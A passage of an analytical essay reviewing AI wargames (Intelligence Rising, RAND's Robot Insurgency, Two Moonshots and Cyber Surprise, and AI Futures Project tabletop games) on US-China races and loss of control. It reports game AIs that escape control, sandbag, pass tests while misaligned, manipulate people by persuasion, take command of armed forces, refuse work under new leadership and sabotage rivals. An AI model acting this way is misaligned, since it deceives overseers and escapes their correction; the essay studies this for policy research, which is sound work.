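When players portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically, the race often ended in last-minute talks, but the two states usually couldn't find terms that satisfied both. Some teams hurriedly drafted agreements, but defections then led to cyberattacks or fighting in the final minutes.

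Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to each state's fear that the other would win the race and use RTAI to impose its values permanently. In their example, China promises to let Western states build their own RTAI even if China gets there first, but nothing would force China to keep that promise once it had the technology. The West might trust the promise if both sides had built safeguards into their systems and could inspect each other's. That would require cooperation on the most secret technology either side had, which a team could hardly arrange in the last ten minutes of a game.

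So the negotiators could agree completely about the danger of misaligned AI and still fail to reach a deal, because a deal also had to settle what the loser of the race could keep. The three facilitators came to regard a guarantee of each side's autonomy as critical whenever a single RTAI system was going to dominate. In the earlier payoff table, such a guarantee makes a rival's victory less bad, so a state needs less confidence in its rival before it stops racing.

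Changes of government in Washington could also undo an agreement. The game has an American presidential election every two turns, decided by dice with some allowance for events. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted cooperation, because other states could no longer rely on American promises. Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 (*Seeing the future of AI*) that race conditions in the game were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". The damage depended on how the players portrayed the new president, however, and the facilitators found that even American players were not good at switching from one party's president to the other's.

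The best results came in games where players recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and signed agreements with strong verification. Even then, a facilitator typically rolled a die to decide whether the RTAI was safe.

### How poor safety could provoke an attack

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when a country's leading AI companies neglected safety, the opposing state sometimes used military force against their projects, rather than asking for a joint halt as people who hope for cooperation would expect. This was most common when the race had narrowed to two American companies that were neglecting safety to beat each other, and China was the state that attacked.

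From China's perspective, if the American system turns out to be safe, the United States may dominate China for good, and if it is unsafe, everyone loses. Destroying the data centres, or at least delaying the project, prevents both outcomes.

A warning can strengthen this temptation, as the invented payoffs from the earlier example show. A state that has stopped racing while its rival carries on expects −1.18 if the danger is 2 percent and −3.7 if it is 30 percent. If an attack certainly stopped the rival's project and nobody built the AI, the state would get 0, minus its losses from the attack. It should therefore be willing to lose up to 1.18 by attacking in the first case and up to 3.7 in the second. An agreement to pause would give it the same benefit without a war, so it should prefer one if it thinks the rival would accept and comply. If it has given up on an agreement, better evidence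 of danger makes an attack more attractive.

It is unclear how many of the attacks had much to do with safety. The runner-up often attacked simply to avoid losing. The study's 2024 preprint describes this as a frequent result of races, and the journal version says it happened "in quite a few games", but neither gives a number. The facilitators also often saw projects with very good safety work fail because a state that was behind started a conflict to prevent its rival's permanent dominance. If leading states were attacked even when their safety work was good, poor safety can have been only part of the motive.

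In the facilitators' experience, military conflict never improved the outcome of a game. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the surviving teams a strong reason to deploy whatever they had.

China took part in these attacks even though the people who played its government tended to give safety considerable weight. They assigned researchers to it and raised it with American companies. The facilitators judged them at least as diligent as the players of the American government, and judged both governments more responsible than the companies. When China won the race, the risk from the AI itself was often as low as the players could make it.

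This was partly because the Chinese government team had more control. It usually planned its turns with the Chinese company, though they were separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate, so it could direct the company's researchers towards safety. The American government had to bargain with its companies. The rules added to this difference, since an American team that tried to nationalise a company had to pass extra checks for opposition in Congress or the courts.

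These results show how a mostly European and American group of players, many of them already interested in AI safety, imagined the Chinese government. The facilitators noticed that many players were much less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones. China was also often behind in the race, and a state that is behind gains from persuading the leading state to be careful, whether or not it is worried itself.

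### A broken agreement, as the players told it

The facilitator and three of the players later wrote separate accounts of one online game, which was probably among the 43. Gruetzemacher ran it for people from AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to AI safety research. Two people played the United States, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet.

The American team wanted an international institution that would promote safety research and stop work on new capabilities. After six years of game time, all four teams had signed what they called the Singapore Agreement. The United States would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and all safety research would be public. But the agreement had no arbiter and did not cover the game's other AI companies, which the facilitator controlled. Those companies went on developing more capable AI.

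China's player had asked for the role because he expected the others to be kind and cooperative, and so easy to outmanoeuvre. He hoped this would teach them to be careful when cooperating with ruthless actors. He negotiated patiently in public and asked for small concessions, but he had been secretly building up cyber power since the first turn, knowing that a three-point lead held for a full turn would win the game. An early draft of the agreement required China to accept a ban on hacking and give up a point of cyber power. He left that line out of the revised text he posted, and the American player signed in a hurry without noticing.

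China then came close to winning on cyber power. An American player suggested to Alphabet that it research autonomous cyber weapons to deny China the win, while the United States looked the other way. This broke the agreement the Americans had spent most of the game promoting.

Alphabet's player saw an opportunity to go beyond what the Americans had approved. He worried that one of the companies outside the agreement would reach transformative AI first, and he thought Alphabet should get there before them because it had the most researchers and had done the most safety work. He therefore researched human-level decision-making, a step towards AGI. He meant to do it in secret but did not understand how secret moves worked, so everyone found out at once.

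China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers with military and cyber forces. China's player wrote afterwards that stopping AGI had protected international security but had also helped him contain the United States, and that Alphabet's violation gave him a moral justification that was hard to dispute. The Americans first offered to submit to Chinese rule to avert catastrophe, but the offer failed on a dice roll. They then defended Alphabet while it tried to complete AGI with its few remaining researchers, but that failed too. The United States launched a nuclear strike on China, but a Chinese-led coalition still won on cyber power.

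In Gruetzemacher's summary, Alphabet broke the agreement unilaterally. According to the American player, the United States had already agreed to overlook a smaller violation, but the facilitator's summary omits this deal. The findings on all 43 games depend largely on what facilitators noticed and remembered, and private deals between teams are easy to miss.

The players' accounts also show that no new evidence about AI safety came up before the agreement collapsed. The Americans cheated because China was nearing a victory condition. The American player later regretted cheating and thought he should have accepted another team's victory as better than everybody's defeat. But he had also felt that he ought to play competitively to make the game fun. He said that the rules did not reward cooperation and that he had pursued it early on only because he liked the idea. He wished for a version that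 all the teams could win together.

China chose to develop CAIS and delayed full deployment for years to check its safety, but it did so only after its rivals were beaten. Gruetzemacher rolled a ten-sided die to decide whether the system was safe, and it was.

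## RAND's simulated White House meetings on rogue AI and on a Chinese lead

Players of Intelligence Rising knew that advanced AI might be unsafe, but before deploying a particular system they usually had no sign that it was dangerous. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, players get much stronger evidence. They learn that AI agents have escaped human control, spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

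The scenario belongs to the Day After AGI series of two-hour, two-turn exercises. In each exercise, 10 to 16 players act as the principals of the National Security Council and advise the president. No team plays China, so the players never find out how Beijing would have reacted to their advice. RAND sets the scenario 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that politics and technology have changed little by then. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first response.

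Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, 33 of them analysts from RAND and other research organisations. In the third run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. In the fourth, all 11 were current or former government officials, three of them at principal level. Because the groups differed so much, anything all four agreed on was probably not just a habit of think-tank analysts. But RAND mostly invited people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, and a real cabinet might include several members who had done neither.

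### An attack by an unknown culprit

When the first turn begins, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that run water and power supplies. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. The players do not learn who is responsible, and all four groups discussed the most likely culprit.

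What they wanted to do about China depended on the answer.

- If China had launched the attack, players said, it was an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, the United States might need a broad international coalition, and players would want China in it.
- If a rogue AI agent had done it, the United States would need China's cooperation quickly, so that the two countries could lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

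Players thought they could not prepare for the first case and the third at once. It would be very hard to mobilise rapidly against China in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea while trying to work closely with it against the agent. To contain the agent together, the two governments might have to tell each other which of their networks were compromised, and neither would want to share that with a country preparing to fight it.

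So the players had to choose before they knew who was responsible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that cooperating with a guilty China does 3 units of harm, because China gains time to move against Taiwan, and that mobilising against an innocent China does 1 unit, because the agents spread while the two governments confront each other. If q is the chance that China is responsible, the expected harm is 3q from cooperating and 1 − q from mobilising. The president should then mobilise whenever q is above 25 percent, so at 30 percent the United States would mobilise against a country it thought was probably innocent.

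If the losses were reversed, so that letting the agents spread was the mistake with a loss of 3, the president should mobilise only when q was above 75 percent. Evidence that uncontrolled AI is very dangerous could therefore make cooperation more likely even before anyone had established who was responsible, but only if officials considered a rogue AI a plausible culprit.

Players in the exercises did not know whether more attacks were coming, and they said this uncertainty would incline them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

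Players also looked for "no-regret" options, meaning steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A government can do all of this without deciding whether China is an enemy or a partner. A quiet inquiry to Beijing might also have been useful whoever was responsible, but Smith and colleagues do not list it as a no-regret option.

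### What players wanted once the agents were confirmed

In the second turn, the players receive confirmation that AI agents carried out the attack. The agents do not communicate with anyone, so the players must guess the agents' goals.

Participants in all four runs now said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. Smith and colleagues do not report how many people in each group said so or whether anyone disagreed.

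Players had good reason to think they needed China. The United States could clean its own networks, but the agents could return from networks it did not control. Some of the robots it wanted to shut down might also have been made abroad, in which case it would need the manufacturers' help.

Participants wanted a back channel (a private line of communication) to China for dealing with a rogue AI agent. They thought the two governments should set it up before any crisis, so that officials could become familiar with the threat and later use it to coordinate a response. They also wanted plans for rapid diplomacy, because they doubted that anyone could arrange international cooperation from scratch in the time the scenario allowed.

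In one of the runs, participants also noticed that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so ordinary means of communication would be unreliable. That would presumably include a call to Beijing. Each side would need to know that it was talking to the other and that the agents had not altered the message.

Other RAND researchers reached a similar view about preparation without using a game. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that neither country could manage the dangers of misused AGI on its own, which it says include autonomous agents that trigger crises. It warns that cooperation "will not emerge organically" and would take deliberate diplomacy. The paper suggests building on the November 2024 agreement between the two countries' leaders that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.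 Smith and colleagues published the participants' request for a back channel in October 2025, eleven months before Washington announced a real channel with Beijing for AI incidents.

Everything the four groups said about China was a recommendation, which they could make without giving anything up or getting a rival to agree. Some teams in Intelligence Rising signed agreements and then secretly broke them, but Robot Insurgency had no agreements for players to break.

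Participants may also have cared less about the back channel than the word "vital" suggests. Smith and colleagues name three capabilities that emerged as priorities: rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. A line to Beijing is on their longer list but not among these three.

### Deterring China and building more AI

Players who wanted China's help also expressed strong concern that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis while the United States was busy with the cyberattack, and they asked for flexible ways to deter this. Smith and colleagues do not say whether the players asked before or after the agents were confirmed.

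The United States could try to deter China from attacking Taiwan and still work with it on the AI agents. A private warning about Taiwan would probably damage that work less than a naval deployment. If the United States did send ships, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether they were there to deter a Chinese attack or to prepare an American one.

In all four runs, players also wanted to attack the agents themselves but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment with a burst of energy. If some of the infected data centres were in China, using such a weapon on them without China's permission would also be an attack on China. The two governments would therefore need to talk even if the United States only wanted to destroy the agents.

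In every run, at least some participants argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against cyberattacks carried out with AI, and they wanted plans for developing and deploying such defences quickly. This is a reasonable response to agents that act faster than people can, but it also means that some players saw an AI catastrophe as a reason to build more AI.

Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five kinds of plan that came out of the discussions. None involves pausing the development of advanced AI, either by the United States alone or together with China, or letting the two countries inspect each other's AI projects. The players had been asked to deal with an attack already under way, so they may not have got as far as discussing the AI race that might lead to another one.

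The United States and China could work together to remove rogue agents from their networks while keeping their laboratories running and their places in the race. If they halted work on the next generation of AI, the leading country would lose part of its lead. Robot Insurgency is therefore evidence that American experts would want China's help in a disaster, but much weaker evidence that they would agree to stop racing.

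### Two Moonshots: reports of a Chinese AGI programme

In the Two Moonshots scenario, no AI system has done anything wrong. US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support, saying it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI.

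RAND ran the scenario six times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who stressed safety tended to recommend steps towards an entente, an understanding between rivals that falls short of an alliance, and were willing to give up some of America's advantage over China to get it.

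An entente in which the United States gave up part of its lead would require a larger concession than the back channel in Robot Insurgency. The payoff models would also predict it, since a player who sees a race as more dangerous has more to gain from a joint halt. But nothing in the scenario showed that an AI system was misaligned, so the difference between players probably came from views they already held. People who worry about AI may also trust diplomacy more in general. The result does not show whether evidence of misalignment would have changed the other players' minds.

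In Two Moonshots, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage called for a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Katzke and Futerman argue, however, that anyone who expects a decisive advantage from AI should favour restraint, because they should also expect a more dangerous race. The participants may have rejected this reasoning or never considered it.

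Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies. They also looked for ways to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. But they were unsure whether to believe China's timetable, which assumed technical progress that might not happen, or the American company, which had an obvious interest in telling the government that it had reached AGI. Officials might similarly doubt a warning that an AI system was misaligned, particularly if it came from a company or government that would gain from being believed.

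### Cyber Surprise: when the AI might be out of control

In another scenario, Cyber Surprise, players faced a Chinese lead and a possible loss of control at the same time. RAND held six sessions in 2025, in which its analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials again played the principals. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, summarises the results.

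The scenario begins when US intelligence discovers that China has an advanced AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse and write software and fix weaknesses in software. American agencies have long had secret access to Chinese networks, but they are starting to lose it because someone is fixing weaknesses in those networks at unprecedented speed.

Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points towards Beijing but is inconclusive. The Chinese state may have launched the attacks, an AI system may be acting beyond its operators' control, or a third party may be exploiting the confusion.

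Many participants argued for aggressive countermeasures. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO, or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it was lost. Others suggested an intelligence operation to obtain the model. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it" and feared that the balance of power would shift permanently in China's favour. They were prepared to risk retaliation to prevent that.

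A secret way into a Chinese network stops working once someone repairs the flaw that made it possible. In this scenario, each day the players spent waiting for better evidence of who was behind the attacks might therefore have left them with fewer ways to respond. The pressure to act quickly came from an improvement in China's defences, and it would have existed even if LING MAO had attacked nobody.

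Some participants in Robot Insurgency wanted the United States to develop AI for cyberdefence as quickly as possible. In Cyber Surprise, China has an AI system called LING MAO that is good at cyberdefence, and many American players wanted to sabotage it. If the United States responded to a loss of control by rushing to build such a system, Chinese officials might well want to sabotage it too.

Many players favoured escalation even though an AI might have escaped its operators. That was only one of several possible explanations for the attacks, and the players had little reliable intelligence about LING MAO or even about how far comparable American models had progressed. Asking Beijing might not have settled the matter, because China could say it had lost control of its system either truthfully or to avoid blame for attacks it had ordered.

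The article does not mention anyone proposing to approach Beijing, though a short summary could easily omit a minority view. RAND treats the scenario as relevant to loss of control, including it as one of the five in *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026.

RAND has since designed Breakwater, a game specifically about attacks on a rival's AI projects. Rivals face each other in Breakwater, whereas all the players in Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise are on the American side. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) says the game is meant to explore when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the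 competition more or less stable. Evidence of misalignment could be one such factor, but the researchers do not single it out. They describe their findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so it is too soon to use Breakwater as evidence that rivals would attack or negotiate.

### Whether loss of control made the difference

Players were readiest to work with China in the one situation where they knew that an AI system had escaped human control.

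| Situation | Runs | Evidence of loss of control | Advice about China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, culprit unknown | 4 | One possible explanation | Confront it or cooperate, depending on who was responsible |
| Robot Insurgency, agents confirmed | The same 4 | Confirmed | Cooperate to contain the agents |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | None, only a general risk | Counter it, outpace it or seek an entente |
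| Cyber Surprise | 6 | One possible explanation | Many favoured sabotage or other aggressive measures |

The change between the two turns of Robot Insurgency is the most useful comparison, because the same people were responding to the same attack. But they learned at the same time that AI agents were out of control and that China had not ordered the attack, and either fact could have made them more willing to cooperate.

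Players seem to have favored cooperating with China largely because they had ruled it out as the attacker. They would also have wanted China in a coalition if terrorists had carried out the attack, even though no AI would have escaped human control in that case. Loss of control probably still mattered, because players said that a rogue agent would require rapid cooperation with China, but described Chinese participation against terrorists only as desirable. Agents spreading through every country's networks give the United States a more urgent need for Chinese help than a terrorist group would.

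RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games about a different kind of AI crisis, economic disruption. Players worried that adopting AI faster to keep pace with China would make the United States less stable and that slowing down would lose ground to China, and they found no easy answer. Mass unemployment caused by AI might hurt both countries, but the United States would not need China's help with it in the way it would against AI agents on Chinese networks.

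RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games built on a scenario in which China exploits Americans' fears about jobs and AI safety, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The paper recommends closer coordination with allies and a wider choice of "asymmetric" responses, which avoid meeting an opponent on its own terms. Officials with such a campaign in mind might suspect that a real alarm about AI safety was another Chinese operation.

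The third scenario, Viral Uplift, is closer to Robot Insurgency because it involves a danger that crosses borders. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The danger comes from people misusing AI, not from AI escaping human control. Participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also debated which acts should count as crossing a threshold for escalation or deterrence.

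Shenk and colleagues do not include cooperation with China among the main findings they highlight, but this is only weak evidence that it mattered less in the pandemic, because the main findings of Robot Insurgency also leave out the back channel to Beijing. The scenarios also had different players and stories, and RAND did not design them to isolate the effect of losing control.

The exercises suggest that an AI crisis makes American players want to work with China when they believe that China is not responsible and that they cannot contain the danger without China's help. A confirmed loss of control can meet both conditions, as it did in Robot Insurgency. The unconfirmed loss of control in Cyber Surprise did not meet both, as the system that might have escaped was Chinese and China seemed to be pulling ahead.

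Robot Insurgency leaves open what players would have done if they had known the escaped agents came from China. Players wanted to trace agents to their origin or owner, and to tell an accident from an intentional attack, because the answers would affect how they responded. They thought the information might help them rally other countries against a dangerous attacker. If a Chinese laboratory had released the agents by mistake, it would still have caused 26 deaths in Los Angeles. The United States would need China's help to contain the agents but might also want to punish it.

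Smith and colleagues say that players in future runs may be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly. That would show whether groups choose cooperation sooner when they identify the agents sooner. RAND could also vary who built the agents to test whether American players would still want to work with China when the escaped AI was Chinese.

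## The AI Futures Project's exercises with a player acting as the AI

RAND scripted the escaped agents in Robot Insurgency, but in the AI Futures Project's games a player acts as the AI. The other players don't know the AI's goals and have to judge them from whatever evidence they can get, as real officials would.

The project does not appear to have published a count of how its games ended. The available evidence comes from its own short description and from a handful of players who wrote or talked about their games afterwards. All of it is anecdotal, and people are more likely to recount a game that surprised them.

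### How the game works

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. The project has run it more than 30 times, and players have included congressional staffers, journalists and researchers from the leading AI companies.

Play starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human. China is close behind and has stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, so it can run its own copy. The organisers start there because they think it is the last point at which their scenario's predictions are at all robust. They expect governments to consider extreme moves soon afterwards.

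Steven Adler wrote in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* about playing the AI in June 2025. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. Two played the US president and his chief of staff, and another represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, during which the AI became more capable.

Adler began by rolling dice to determine his character's values. The resulting AI would put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity if it had to choose, though it wasn't evil. He noted that a real superintelligence would probably have made better plans than any of his. A human in the role may therefore make a misaligned AI look easier to beat than it would be.

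On the other hand, players who know that dice decide the AI's values have reason to suspect the AI from the start, whereas many real officials would not suspect it.

The AI Futures Project describes the outcomes only in general terms. Most games end with somebody developing superintelligence. Players launch cyberattacks in every game, sometimes one side invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. In some games, the governments pay too little attention and the leading company ends up with the power. According to the episode description for The Win-Win Podcast's *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025), an interview with Kokotajlo, many games end with one person taking over the world. Neither summary mentions a pause, though some games had one. If most games ended in superintelligence, a lasting pause must have been unusual.

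### A worried Washington and a worried Beijing

One player took part in two games that differed mainly in which government feared AI, and compared them afterwards.

The first exercise resembled Kokotajlo's story *AI 2040: Plan A*. The US government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the player would expect in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

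The group called the second game "Optimal China". This time the Chinese government was worried and competent. It would accept neither a catastrophe that ended humanity nor American dominance through AI. The other players acted as they expected the real AI companies, safety researchers and European governments to act. Neither the US government nor the leading American company cared much about the risk of an AI takeover. China failed to bring about a pause, and the AIs won easily.

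In both games, being worried was part of one government's assigned role, so nobody in Washington or Beijing had to be convinced by a failed safety test or an escaped model. The games therefore test what a worried government can achieve, but they can't show whether evidence of misalignment would make a government worried.

The briefs also made the worried government competent, so skill, more than fear, may explain some of the first game's success. Only one run of each version has been reported, and the dice may have produced a much more dangerous AI in one run than in the other.

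Kokotajlo is less optimistic than the first game would suggest. His team estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that Plan A or something like it will happen, according to the summary of 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. Even if it happened, he would expect roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

### What each side could expect without a deal

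The player who compared the games thought that China had much less leverage than the United States because it had less computing power and less international influence. If talks failed, the United States would probably beat China in the race, and both would face the same risk of an AI takeover. If the United States feared the AI, it could therefore offer China almost any share of the future and expect it to accept. But if only China feared the AI, it had little to offer an American government that expected to win.

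With the payoffs from the earlier example, winning is worth 1, a rival's win −1, and a loss of control −10 to both countries. If the United States has a 90 percent chance of winning a race that does not end in a loss of control, its expected payoff without a deal is 0.8 × (1 − p) − 10p, where p is its estimate of the probability of a loss of control. China's expected payoff is −0.8 × (1 − p) − 10p, where p is China's own estimate.

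A deal would prevent the loss of control and divide the benefits of AI. If the United States gets a share s, its payoff is 2s − 1 and China's is 1 − 2s, so an even split gives each 0.

| Game | Who is worried | US payoff without a deal | China's payoff without a deal | Deals both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like Plan A | US (p = 0.3), not China (p = 0.02) | −2.44 | −0.98 | Any that gives China at least 1 percent |
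| Like Optimal China | China (p = 0.3), not the US (p = 0.02) | 0.58 | −3.56 | Any that gives the US at least 79 percent |

With these invented numbers, a deal is possible in both games, but in the second China would have to accept about a fifth of the benefits, which it should still prefer to racing. However, the brief for Optimal China said that American dominance was unacceptable, and a deal this lopsided might well have counted as dominance. The brief may therefore have required the Chinese team to refuse the only kind of agreement that an unworried United States had reason to sign.

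Without an agreement, even a worried state has reason to keep racing, as the earlier table with unequal beliefs showed. In Optimal China, the player thought China would still be in a difficult position even if it were ahead on safety and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power.

China also had very little time. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, so if each round represented three months, China would have had three rounds to win over other governments, negotiate with a reluctant United States and start a pause.

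Kokotajlo agreed that China's situation was rough, but he thought its team could have been bolder. He wanted to replay the game to see whether China could win by pressing for a deal earlier and harder.

Starting earlier would have eased the shortage of time. It would have done less to persuade the American government to accept equal terms, because a government that expected to win safely had no more reason to accept them in the first month than in the ninth. China would have needed either to convince the Americans that the danger was real or to make them less sure of winning.

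In the example, suppose China could credibly threaten to sabotage enough American data centres to cut the US chance of winning from 90 to 60 percent. The expected American payoff without a deal would then fall from 0.58 to about 0, and an even split would become acceptable to the US. The calculation leaves out the harm from a war that the threat could start.

Optimal China did include an attack on data centres. Conventional missiles destroyed much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan more important because a month of its chip production was now a larger share of what remained. For instance, if Taiwan's monthly output had been equal to 4 percent of the world's computing power and the strikes destroyed 60 percent of the total, the same output would have risen to 10 percent. An attack meant to slow AI down could therefore give both countries a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan.

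According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo now recommends that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, an approach that depends less on a bargain. He argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. If he is right, a pause would shrink the American lead less than Vance feared, though China could still use the time to catch up with what the Americans had already done. China does not have the same option, because slowing its own companies would do little to slow American ones.

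### Signs that players missed or misread

A worried China might have changed American minds by pointing to proof that an American AI was misaligned. In Optimal China, the American companies had no such proof themselves.

The AI in that game sought power but accepted some ethical limits. The companies tested mainly for flagrantly harmful acts, which the AI would not have committed, so they missed the misalignment. The AI gained influence largely by persuasion. Once AI advisers became good enough, everyone with power needed one, and the AIs used any conflict between people to advance their own goals.

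Passing tests can be weak evidence that an AI like this is aligned, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose players think there is a 50 percent chance that the AI is misaligned. An aligned AI passes the tests 95 percent of the time, and a misaligned one that avoids flagrant acts passes 80 percent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the AI is misaligned is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.95), or about 46 percent. A company could therefore truthfully announce that its model had passed every test when the model was almost as likely to be misaligned as before.

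The player who described the game also saw how persuasion could make a safe AI dangerous. An AI might start out letting its developers correct it and obeying the document they wrote about how it should behave. If it then influenced them, they might rewrite the document to reflect the AI's own values. Tests done at the beginning would not detect that.

In another game, players made the opposite mistake and assumed that an aligned Western AI was misaligned. Whenever Western governments tried to find out what it could do, they learned that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability, which horrified the other Western players. After the game, the AI's player explained that the goal had been to ensure a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

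Sandbagging is reasonable cause for alarm, because a misaligned AI could do it to hide how dangerous it was. In this game, though, a government that told its rival about the sandbagging would have been sincere but wrong about what the behavior meant.

### What governments did when the evidence was unclear

Two groups played the game in parallel at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, California, in November 2024. In both games, the AI turned out to have good values, but the human players had to make decisions without knowing that.

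In the podcast The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, host Nathan Labenz described the group in which he played the companies' safety teams, the public and the press. He ran safety tests on the AI, which passed but sometimes behaved in ways nobody expected and solved problems by methods nobody understood. Labenz thought no result he could get in so short a time could justify continuing to race, since a deceptive AI might pass any test he ran.

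Labenz asked the player running OpenAI to limit the speed of development and threatened to go public if the company didn't. It refused, arguing that China would otherwise overtake it. He then had some of the safety staff resign and warn Congress, while others stayed because the tests were passing. Congress formed a committee that did little. Mass protests and then bombings of data centres followed, but none of this slowed the company.

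The organisers had told players to do what the real people and institutions would do, so OpenAI's refusal was one player's prediction about the company. That player was also responding to an ambiguous sign. Confirmed deception would have been harder to dismiss, but players could still have made the argument about China.

China knew that it was a step behind and might soon be unable to resist an American superintelligence. War broke out over Taiwan. Players decided the outcome of such events by averaging their estimates of the odds and then rolling dice. They gave the United States roughly an even chance of winning. The fighting sank ships and shut down chip factories.

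The AI then offered to win the war if the president gave it control of the armed forces. The president felt there was no choice and agreed. The AI gave the United States a clear advantage, and China accepted a face-saving peace instead of using nuclear weapons. The players learned only afterward that the AI was benign.

The president took a huge risk on an AI whose alignment nobody could confirm, because losing to China seemed the more immediate danger. If the dice had made the AI misaligned, the decision would have put an army under its control.

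The writer Zvi Mowshowitz played OpenAI in the other group, as he recounts in *AI 92 behind the curve* (2024). He gave his alignment team what it insisted on and at one point tried to raise its concerns with the president. The president's player received the warning and could have acted on it, but she was busy with geopolitics and did not respond, so she never weighed it against the race.

This group reached a pause near the end, but it was too loose to work. Mowshowitz thought the AIs would presumably have prevented a stricter one. The game ended well only because the dice had given the AIs almost ideal values. He considered misaligned AIs much more likely in such a scenario, and wrote that with them things would have gone badly one way or another.

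He also became more convinced that people would eventually trust their AIs with everything. An AI would only need to seem helpful and aligned, because anyone who didn't rely on their AI would expect to lose to a rival who did. A collective agreement could prevent this, but it would have to cover both how much each government let its AI decide and how fast companies built new ones.

The most encouraging report comes from Mowshowitz, who had heard that the one time people with something like a national security background played the game, it was "rather hopeful in key ways". He did not say what those ways were. People with that background would be closer to the decisions in a real crisis than most of the players at The Curve, so a detailed account of their game would be valuable.

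### When the AI refused to continue

In some games, the AIs themselves slowed the race. In one, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build far more capable successors because they did not expect to be able to control them. They did this without a treaty, out of much the same fear that is supposed to make governments stop.

In a different game, the Trump administration had taken over the leading American AI company. The company's AI wanted humanity to flourish but did not trust the new leadership, so it refused to work on more advanced AI until people it trusted were in charge. But the race with China continued, and the AI was willing to sabotage Chinese progress in the meantime. Officials in Beijing could easily have mistaken such sabotage for an American attack, even though officials in Washington had lost control of the AI.

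## Showing a rival the evidence and letting it check

The back channel that RAND's participants wanted would let Washington warn Beijing about a dangerous AI, but Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe the warning.

### Why a warning is easy to discount

Suppose Washington tells Beijing that an American model has deceived its developers and that both countries should stop training more powerful ones. Chinese officials might suspect a bluff to slow them down, or blame the problem on one American company's mistake. Washington could address both doubts by handing over test records or the model itself, but Beijing would then learn a lot about how the company builds its AI.

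Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, points out that a state can rarely change its reputation quickly. Foreign observers will nearly always find something that fits their existing suspicions, and when a state's words and actions conflict, they go by the actions. A warning from Washington would therefore look like a bluff if American companies carried on training. It would be more credible if the United States had already paused, because a bluffing government would not want to use up its lead. But Vice President Vance was worried about just such a one-sided pause.

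*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, describes a case in which China changed its rules after a scientific scandal. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. Scientists around the world protested, and the Chinese government punished him and later required central approval for research on human gene editing. But He Jiankui had announced the work himself, so the government did not have to rely on a rival's claim. China also did not risk losing a race by forbidding the practice.

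### How far a report should change the listener's mind

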